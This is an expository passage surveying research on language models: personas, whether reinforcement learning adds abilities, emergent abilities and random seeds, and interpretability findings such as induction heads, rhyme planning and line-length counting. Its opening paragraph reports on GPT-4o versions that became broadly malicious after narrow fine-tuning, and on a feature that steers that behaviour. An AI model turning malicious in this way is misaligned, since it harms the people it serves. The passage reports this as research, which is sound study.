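Lu and colleagues (2025) found more specific evidence, a direction in the activity of several assistants that they named the Assistant Axis. The Assistant lies at one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. Pushing a model's activity toward the other end made the model respond as if it were not an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent people who resemble an assistant. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. One feature had become more active in these versions, and raising or lowering it made the bad behaviour stronger or weaker. The feature was also active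 on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

These interventions support the second claim of the persona selection model, since the features that changed the Assistant's behaviour also respond to characters in ordinary text. Researchers disagree about how far to trust features found in this way. Marks and colleagues also point out that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates. If so, researchers will find more of the pre-training features because those are easier to recognise.

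### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Most of this evidence concerns manner and character, for which a few examples go a long way. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to make models better at solving problems, and Marks and colleagues say that post-training grew substantially during 2025. In the most common version for maths and code, a program checks the model's answer and gives a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training raises the average reward:

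$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r\,]$$

This formula does not include human text, so a solution that no person would have written earns the same reward as one from a textbook. Reinforcement learning can create abilities from scratch. In 2017, networks that started with random weights learned through it to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games. Researchers disagree about whether it also creates new abilities in language models.

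Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly didn't. They let each model try a problem k times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on a single try. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 per cent chance on the first and none on the second. With one try per problem, the average score rises from 1 to 45 per cent. With 256 tries, where one success is enough, the base model averages 92 per cent and the trained model only 50, because it can no longer solve the second problem.

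Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew into the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. The team checked some of the working by hand to see whether the base models had reached the right answers by chance. For 24 of the 25 very hard school problems that the base model eventually got right, at least one correct solution had valid reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

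This is good evidence that the reinforcement learning of early 2025 mainly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggested that longer training, or training on tasks with many steps, might do more. For some of the programming and image tests, they started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, so those results do not show what the models had learned from prediction alone.

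Other work from 2025 supports both sides. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text, and another in which small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base models and assistants lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial. The dispute was still going on in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) appeared, with a title that contradicts Yue and colleagues almost word for word. Marks and colleagues write that it is very poorly understood how far post-training only draws out existing abilities. They expect the view that it does only this to become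 less accurate as post-training grows.

The answer also depends on the length of the task. If a base model gets each step of a 100-step task right 90 per cent of the time, it will finish about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost always fail a test that allows 256 tries. If training raises the success rate per step to 99 per cent, the model will finish 37 per cent of the time. It can then do a task it almost never finished before, because training made it more reliable at steps it could already usually do. For a coding agent that works for hours, there may be no practical difference between making old abilities more reliable and creating a new one.

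### What "emerges from next-token prediction" can mean

The models that Askell and colleagues tested in 2021 had been trained only to predict text, and with the right prompt they could hold a conversation that people found useful. Prediction had given them the language, much of the knowledge, and the ability to continue text in the voice of a range of characters, including a helpful one.

The claim that conversation comes from next-token prediction is less accurate for an assistant in 2026. Its character, its refusals and much of its consistency over a long conversation depend on post-training. Instruction tuning usually still trains the model to predict the next token, but reinforcement learning does not, and it may account for a good deal of an assistant's skill at long problems.

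Even base models are no longer a clean test of what a model can learn from human writing alone. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots has entered the pre-training data and appears to influence how new assistants behave. Anthropic has also trained models on stories about admirable AI systems in a stage between pre-training and post-training. If a base model from 2026 readily acts as an assistant, it may have learned to do so partly from text about earlier assistants.

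## Whether the objective predicts what models can and cannot do

Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, is a good first test of whether the training objective explains the ability to converse. Its developers trained it only to predict the next token, on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, so later training cannot explain how well it converses. There was also little text by or about AI assistants for a model to learn from at the time, and the developers deleted messages from accounts with "bot" in the username. If a low loss on human dialogue requires the ability to converse, models with a lower loss should be better to talk to. A strong explanation would also let people predict which tasks will be hard for models, and how large a model must be to start doing them.

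### Lower loss and better conversation

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, compared versions of the chatbot Meena that differed in size, design and length of training. They measured each version's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on test conversations. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2, or a loss of 2.32 nats. Its average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among about ten equally likely tokens.

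Crowd workers then judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis" but would suit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer counts as specific. A version's score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. The second criterion kept very dull programs from scoring well. One that answered "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement made sense 70 per cent of the time, but it scored only 35 per cent overall because none of its replies were specific.

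The workers judged replies to 1,477 fixed openings of one to three turns, and also held 100 free conversations of at least 14 turns with each version. Differences in perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in scores in the free conversations (R² = 0.93) and 94 per cent on the fixed openings. This close match surprised the team, because earlier automatic measures of chatbot quality had agreed poorly with human ratings. The best version scored 72 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for people chatting with each other.

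This is the most direct evidence that models that predict dialogue better also converse better. But the versions with a lower loss also tended to be larger or to have had more training, so anything else that improves with size or training would have shown a similar correlation. The ratings did not cover arithmetic, factual questions or long discussions. Adiwardana and colleagues said it was unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities.

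The score could also rise without any change in the loss. In about a third of the free chats, the best version began to repeat itself towards the end. One user asked whether it was lying and was told again that it would love to go to Japan. By changing how the program picked tokens and adding a rule against repetition, the team raised the score from 72 to 79 per cent, half of the distance to the human score, with the same weights. (Cao and Vempala's theorem says that a suitable network at its lowest loss would have no such easily detected faults, but Meena evidently wasn't one.)

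### Working out failures from the objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to predict from the training objective what language models would be bad at. They borrowed the approach from cognitive science, where researchers try to understand an intelligent system through the problems it developed to solve. They give the example of Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again. One would expect these birds to have good spatial memories, and they do beat scrub jays, which rely less on buried food, in memory tests. Because language models have to predict the next word of internet text, the team predicted that they would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same complexity, and worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. They expected unlikely inputs to hurt performance too, but less.

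To test this, they needed tasks in which probability ought to be irrelevant. One was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and anyone who can count backwards through the alphabet can decode it, whatever the message is. The reason to expect trouble anyway comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{code})\;\propto\;P(\text{code}\mid\text{answer})\;P(\text{answer})$$

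For someone who decodes perfectly, only one answer fits the code, so it doesn't matter how likely that answer was beforehand. If a model knows the cipher imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and their prior likelihood starts to matter. Suppose the correct decoding is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" With invented numbers, the model's imperfect decoding might favour "owl" over "own" by 50 to 1, while "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end such a sentence. The odds are then 20 to 1 in favour of "own", which is what GPT-4 wrote. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's answers should look as if it calculated these probabilities, not that it does.

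They used 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, and made unlikely ones by swapping in odd words and shuffling the order. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. Some of its other results were:

| Task | Common task or likely answer | Score (%) | Rare task or unlikely answer | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of words | Ordinary sentence | 97 | Shuffled words | 53 |
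| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76 | Shift of 2 | 2 |
| Make an acronym | From first letters | 76 | From second letters | 3 |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse alphabetical | 32 |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82 | Descending order | 80 |

The last two rows are a useful check. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appeared about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways. The cipher scores are the strangest, because GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on a shift of 1 and almost nothing on a shift of 2, a gap that nobody who had learned the general method would show. A shift of 1 is the obvious first example, and textbooks mention a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it. With rarer shifts, GPT-4 often produced famous quotations. For example,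 given a sentence about a doctor of humanities with a shift of 10, it wrote the opening of "To be or not to be".

GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on a shift of 13, which didn't fit so well. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web sample, because people use it in forums to hide spoilers. The team suggests that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents.

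The predictions also depend on more than the objective. A perfect predictor would correctly decode a shift cipher with a shift of 2 wherever people post one, since doing so also lowers the loss. GPT-4 failed because a rare task adds so little to the average loss and gives so little practice. To foresee the failure, one has to know roughly what is in the training text and assume that the model has learned it imperfectly. Some of the errors would also be expected from other learners, such as a tired proofreader who misreads "owl" as "own".

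McCoy and colleagues predicted only that some tasks would be harder for models than others, not that models would be unable to do them. They mostly asked models for the answer straight away and expected step-by-step prompts to raise the scores.

### Whether newer models still show the effect

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a harder case for the theory because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to write out its reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated many of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On the cipher with a shift of 13, o1 did much better than GPT-4 on both likely and unlikely sentences, but it still decoded 92 per cent of the most likely sentences and only 47 per cent of the least likely.

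With o1, the difference between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. For acronyms, it scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters. Near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word to be sorted began with "i", o1 did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the answer was an unlikely sentence. Even where the scores were nearly equal, as for acronyms, o1 sometimes used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version.

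Training experiments suggest why reinforcement learning might weaken the effect without removing it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning extended a reasoning skill to a new context only if the pre-training text had included some examples of that context, though about 1 per cent was enough.

Later tests gave mixed results. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) describes questions about plausible and implausible sentences with nested clauses. On hard questions about very complex sentences, reasoning raised a Claude model's score from 18.0 to 58.8 per cent for plausible sentences and from 15.6 to 60.8 per cent for implausible ones, so plausibility no longer helped it. Gemini and DeepSeek models gained more on the plausible sentences, so reasoning doesn't reliably make a model less dependent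 on plausibility.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a test of six recent models on counting letters, a familiar weakness of language models. They answered correctly 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with it. GPT-5.4 got one item wrong in all 100 attempts without reasoning and right in all 100 with it, while two Claude models made no mistakes either way. The test did not compare likely answers with unlikely ones, and could hardly have detected a difference with scores this high. Finding out whether the newest models still favour likely answers would require harder tasks, as it did when McCoy and colleagues tested o1.

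Some researchers think that reasoning models still work largely by recall. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls it "approximate retrieval" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Everyone interviewed for that article accepted that failures found in smaller open models may not carry over to the latest ones. The article also notes that an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in May 2026. Nobody had written that proof before, so it can't have been common in the training text. How often an answer appears in that text may still affect how much effort a model needs to produce it, but these models evidently aren't limited to answers that people have already written down.

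### Why the loss is easy to forecast

Developers forecast the loss of a planned model with a scaling law, a curve that they fit to smaller models and then extend. A common form is

$$L(C)=L_\infty+a\,C^{-b}$$

where C is the computing power used in training, L∞ is a floor that no amount of computing gets below, and a and b are constants. If b were 0.1, ten times the computing power would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor.

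The loss curve can be smooth even if a model learns each ability suddenly. If a model learned 10,000 abilities, each all at once and each lowering the loss by 0.0001 nats, the loss would fall by 1 nat in total, in steps too small to see on a chart. Someone could extend that curve accurately without knowing which abilities come next. Trott points out that the loss at any moment is an average over many contexts, so it combines things that a model may learn at quite different times.

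Now take one token that matters in a conversation, such as the "he" or "she" in a reply that shows whether the model has kept track of whom the speakers are discussing. Suppose such a token comes up once in 1,000 positions, and that a larger model raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.99. The model has gone from guessing to being nearly always right, and the average loss has fallen by

$$\frac{1}{1000}\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5}\approx 0.0007\text{ nats}$$

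A developer who forecasts a loss of 2 nats and is right to within 1 per cent can still be off by 0.02 nats. That is nearly thirty times the effect on the loss of learning to use the right pronoun, so even a forecast this accurate would not help the developer predict whether the next model will follow the conversation.

The same arithmetic suggests that models should learn rare tasks last, because these lower the average loss the least. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested this directly by mixing two artificial tasks, comparing numbers and adding on a clock face, into ordinary pre-training text at frequencies the researchers chose. The models had between 4 million and 4 billion weights, and only the larger ones learned the tasks when they were rare. That control over frequency makes the result better evidence that frequency matters than GPT-4's scores are, since GPT-4's rare tasks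 may have differed from the common ones in other ways.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better, with little in between. They called these abilities emergent. Colin Raffel, who worked on the study, explains in Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?* that the team compared models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on tasks like solving maths word problems or reciting a famous quotation with one word changed. They found the pattern in many tasks. If abilities develop this way, we can't predict how well a large model will perform a task from the results of small ones.

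Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage produced by the scoring. Suppose the right answer to a problem is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, given the ones before it, its score is p¹⁰:

| Probability of each right token | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer right (%) |
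|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90 |

Between the first and third rows, the model improves a great deal but the score barely moves. Between the last two rows, the score rises from 35 to 90 per cent. On a chart of scores against model size, this would look like a new ability, although the model had been getting steadily better at each token. It is therefore better to chart the loss on the right answer, which changes smoothly and may give early warning.

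Raffel accepts that such hidden progress occurs, but doesn't think it makes emergent abilities unreal. He says models do become able to do the task "under the natural definition of performing the task". He has a point, since a ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit is useless. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because the table shows why a score can jump without a sudden change inside the model, while Raffel is describing what a user will notice.

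The mirage explanation also doesn't cover every case. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, Schaeffer's team found that about 8 per cent of the tasks with the sharpest jumps still jumped under smoother scoring.

Conversation is less prone to this problem than arithmetic, because many different replies are acceptable and one odd word seldom ruins a chat. Meena's ratings rose in a nearly straight line as its perplexity fell. But the ratings were averages over hundreds of replies, so they could hide a sudden change in a particular skill, just as the loss does.

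### The same model from different random seeds

Both sides had mostly looked at one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained many copies of the same model, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, some models could handle the longer sums and others mostly failed, with few in between. As model size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size.

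A chart with one model per size can therefore show a jump that is partly luck. Suppose that 30 per cent of copies succeed at one size and 70 per cent at the next. If someone trains one model of each size, there is a 49 per cent chance that the smaller fails and the larger succeeds, which would look like an emergent ability. There is also a 9 per cent chance of the reverse, which would look as if the ability had vanished.

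Some minimum size seemed to be necessary. Single-layer models never solved the longer sums, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on sums of the lengths they had been trained on. Successful copies appeared abruptly at three layers, but most copies succeeded only at considerably larger sizes.

To check whether strict scoring had created the two groups, the team replaced it with a smooth measure, the highest loss on any one token of the answer, averaged over the test problems X:

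$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i\big[-\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\big]$$

The results still fell into two groups. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that jumps are only an effect of scoring.

For a more realistic case, the team used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because training a large one dozens of times would cost too much. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU. They did this 80 times for each proportion of questions. With 5 per cent questions, nearly all the copies scored close to zero because they didn't give answers in the required form. With 10 per cent questions, some copies stayed near zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, which is the score for guessing among four options. With more than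 20 per cent questions, all 80 copies scored at least 25 per cent. A model three times the size had no failures even with 10 per cent questions.

The copies differed mostly in whether they had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is a modest ability. But their losses on the training text as a whole formed one smooth cluster, so nobody could have used those losses to tell which copies had failed.

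The experiment closest to ordinary language tested grammar. Models learned to turn statements into questions, as in "My unicorn does move" and "Does my unicorn move?" All the training examples of this fit two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main auxiliary. Only the second rule produces a grammatical question from a sentence such as "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move". When most of the training text was of a kind that helped models learn the second rule, three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on such sentences. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they had learned the first rule and applied it consistently. Both rules fit the question examples equally well, so nobody could have predicted from the loss on those examples which rule a given model would learn.

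These models were small or partly retrained. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) reports similar results for Pythia, a set of fully pre-trained language models. The paper behind it, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), covers five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to finish repeating a string of numbers. Some models learned it and others of the same size never did, although their training losses were similar. Larger models learned it more often and earlier. In one of the largest, the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose quickly to about 0.6.

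The researchers traced that jump to attention. When they copied the attention patterns of just two components from the model after the jump into the model before it, the earlier model gained most of the improvement. They think training has to search for such patterns, and that it finds them more reliably in larger models because it can search across more components at once.

If so, luck should matter less for any given ability as models grow. Trott has found that Pythia models of the same size but with different seeds make more similar predictions when they are larger. Luck may still matter for abilities at the edge of what a large model can learn, but testing this could require training a leading commercial model eighty times, which no one is likely to do.

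### What a fair test would need

Predictions from the objective have done best when they compared a lower loss with a higher one or a common task with a rare one, and worst when they set limits on what models could do. For example, Bender and Koller claimed that a model trained only on text could not add three and five, but GPT-3 could do such sums. The objective also gave no indication that GPT-4 would manage shifts of 1 and 3 but fail at 2 by such a wide margin, or which copies of a model would learn English questions.

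Even the successful comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because rival explanations often predict the same thing. For example, practice helps most learners, whatever their objective. A fair test would need a prediction, written down in advance, that could turn out wrong. It would also need tasks hard enough that the models sometimes fail, several random seeds at each model size, and scores for single tokens as well as whole answers.

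To test the account based on the objective in conversation, researchers could invent a custom that no real text contains, such as guests always repeating the last word of a question before answering it, while hosts never do. They could add this custom to one training dialogue in a thousand for some models and one in a million for others, and train twenty copies of each. If the account is right, more copies should learn the custom where it is more common, and the copies that get it wrong should tend to give the ordinary reply. If frequency made no difference, or if the mistakes were mostly replies that nobody would make, that would count against the account. Repeating the test after reinforcement learning would show how much of the pattern remains in a finished assistant.

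## What researchers have found inside language models

Training models on an invented custom would show which of them learn it. To find out how a model that has learned it tells the guest from the host, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity and then change it, because activity that looks relevant may have no effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active on the question "What is the color of grass?" and seemed to stand for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no such effect, because that feature mainly served the numerical colour codes that programmers use.

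### Copying from earlier in the text

Each attention step contains several attention heads that work side by side, and each head computes its own weights for the earlier tokens. In 2022 Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a type called the induction head, one of the best-known and simplest mechanisms in language models. It follows a copying rule: if token B came straight after token A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a text that contains "John Smith", where the head makes "Smith" more likely each time "John" comes up again.

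Suppose the text is "Priya Raman rang. Priya", and each name is a single token. The copying takes two heads in different layers:

1. At "Raman", a head in an earlier layer reads the token just before it and adds a record to the vector that this token was "Priya".
2. At the second "Priya", the induction head searches the earlier positions for a record of "Priya" and finds one at "Raman".
3. The induction head copies "Raman" from that position, which raises the probability that "Raman" comes next.

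The rule doesn't depend on any particular name, so it also works for names that never occurred in training, which makes it a simple case of learning from the prompt. Olsson's team measured such learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the gap suddenly widened, and induction heads formed at about the same time. One-layer models can't form these heads and showed no such jump until the team changed their design so that one layer was enough. In small models without feed-forward steps, removing the heads also removed most of the benefit of a longer prompt. For larger models, the main evidence was that the heads formed at about the same time as the gap widened.

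The record at "Raman" hardly helps to predict "rang", so the training signal for it has to come from later tokens. Rofin and colleagues point out that their myopic training blocks that signal, so such two-layer arrangements could form under it only by accident.

### The board inside an Othello network

Copying only requires a record of which tokens came before. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on the board game Othello and looked inside it for something more like knowledge of a situation. In Othello, players take turns placing a disc on an 8-by-8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The network received only lists of moves, with one token for each square played and no description of the board.

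Probes could nevertheless read from the network's activity which squares were empty and which colour of disc lay on the others. Li's team then changed the activity so that the probe's output for a disc switched to the other colour. The network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for some boards that no legal game could produce. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler probe was enough if it distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

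Later work was less favourable. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that the network's representation was particularly unreliable in telling apart different boards that allow exactly the same next moves. This fits the finding by Rofin and colleagues that the network represents squares less accurately when they don't affect the next legal move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, argued that the network works out the board with many narrow rules. For example, one neuron might respond only when a certain move has just been played and certain nearby squares are occupied.

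These findings are compatible. Li's intervention shows that the network's moves depend on its internal record of the board, but not how the network computes that record. A large set of local rules could produce a record that is mostly right but fails in unusual positions, whereas a general procedure for flipping discs would not fail in that way.

### Keeping track of a hidden process

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but the words of a conversation leave open what the speakers are thinking, so a predictor can at best track how likely each possibility is.

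Suppose a speaker is either joking or serious. A joking speaker says "ha" on 80 per cent of turns and a serious one on 20 per cent, and after each turn there is a 10 per cent chance that the mood changes. If both moods are equally likely at the start, one "ha" raises the probability of joking to 0.8, and the possible change of mood brings it back to 0.74 for the next turn. A second "ha" takes it to 0.84. The full set of probabilities for the hidden states is called a belief state. If b holds the current probabilities and the token x appears, the rule for updating them is

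$$b'_j=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

where T is the probability that a process in state i produces x and moves to state j.

A belief state can contain more information than is needed to predict the next token. For example, a process might produce two random digits, each 0 or 1, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then start again. The first digit doesn't help predict the second, so a predictor that looked only one step ahead could discard it, but would then be unable to predict the third.

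Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of this process and others like it, then checked whether the networks contained the belief states. When a process has three hidden states, each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For one of the processes, the calculated points form a fractal. The team used linear regression to find the flat projection of the network's activity that best matched the calculated beliefs, and the fractal appeared in it. For the process with the digits, the network also distinguished between belief states that gave the same next-token prediction, but the team had to combine activity from several layers to see this.

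The theory predicted the shape before anyone looked for it, so the result is good support for the argument that a model must track whatever produces the text to reach low loss. But regression is a form of probe, so it doesn't show that the network uses the structure. The method also requires researchers to know the true hidden process. For a real conversation, nobody could list all the hidden states, let alone calculate the correct belief about them after each word.

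### Following an answer through the layers

Researchers can study how a model handles ordinary language, without knowing the process that produced that language, by tracing backwards from a particular output. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a substitute model that replaces the neurons in the feed-forward steps with features people can interpret. The substitute is imperfect and uses the original model's attention weights without explaining them, so the team treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model.

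When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing the features for Dallas made it name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" made it continue with something that wasn't a capital. The model had therefore combined two separable pieces of information, the place and the kind of answer wanted. Swapping in features for a place that wasn't a US state also made the model name that place's capital, but sometimes those features had to be activated more strongly.

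The team found a similar separation across languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the model used many of the same features, along with others that tracked the language. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym in the right language each time. The replacement features had to be set to about six times their normal strength, so the experiment is better evidence that they can change the answer than that they normally determine it.

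The team also traced the exchange in which the model claimed to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, and found the same rough estimate and exact last digit as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

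Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model a first line of verse ending in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model picks one token at a time, they had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

The trace showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed earlier words in the line to fit. In another test, they switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about boxes of books, for example, it described shelves as "vibrant and green". In the "grab it" poem, making the change at any other token did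 not affect the ending.

This is much stronger evidence of planning than being able to predict upcoming words from a model's activity. Planning also fits the training objective, since a word that prepares for a good rhyme makes the later tokens easier to predict. But the team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model wrote the others without planning or the tool missed the plans.

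### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) gives the most complete account of a mechanism in a commercial model. It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line, which it needs to do because much of the text on the internet has lines of a fixed width. People can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only token numbers, which don't show how long the words are.

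In one of the team's prompts, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". It has 42 characters, which leaves room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", takes up 10 with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

The mechanism has three main stages:

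1. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Ten features represent the running count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters.
2. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines and estimate how many characters are left.
3. Later layers combine the estimate with the length of the likely next word, and raise the probability of a line break if the word won't fit.

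In the model's activity, the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a curve that twists through about six dimensions. A curve can keep neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish within a small space, while a straight line would have to be extremely long to do the same.

To compare the two lengths, one of the model's attention heads rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head therefore attends most strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. This head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but other heads use different offsets, and the heads' combined output distinguishes the two.

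The team tested the account by replacing the model's count at the end of the aluminium prompt with the average activity for other counts. Changing only the curve's six dimensions altered whether the model started a new line. Removing those dimensions greatly increased the loss where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. The team also found strings of characters that disrupt the counting heads and throw off the model's estimate of the length, much as an optical illusion can make a person misjudge length.

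The task is unusual because anyone can compute the correct answer by counting, so researchers know what quantity to look for. They have no comparable guide when a model changes the subject or makes a joke.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Tracing one answer at a time is slow. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced a quicker tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns the activity at any point in a text into a ranked list of words. The team measured how small changes to the vector h at token t and layer ℓ affect the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

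$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Researchers get the list by multiplying a vector by J and then applying the model's usual final step. Because J is an average, the list shows what the activity tends to make the model say, whether as its next word or later.

On the question of how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The team then exchanged such hidden words for others:

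| Task | Exchange | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs of the animal that spins webs | spider for ant | 8 | 6 |
| Famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish for French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Number of characters in a line | counts in the forties for counts in the sixties | 46 | 65 |
| First letter of that number | the same | F | S |

In 50 questions with an unstated middle step, the exchange produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens also showed a planned rhyme in Sonnet 4.5. The model was about to end a line with "coming fight", and exchanging "fight" for "light" made it write "morning light", changing the word before the rhyme as well.

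These word directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but they matter far more than the rest for such questions. The team split the model's representation of each hidden step into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the team held the readable part fixed.

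The model didn't use this part of its activity for other tasks. After researchers swapped Spanish for French there, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. When it only had to keep its lines to the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the counts didn't move the line breaks. The mechanism that Gurnee and colleagues traced can evidently place line breaks without making the count available for an answer. When the model was asked for the count, the number appeared in the lens and affected the reply.

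The team compares this arrangement to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most brain processes run separately and a few contents become widely available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and note that it lacks the feedback loops the theory describes in the brain. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see several close similarities.

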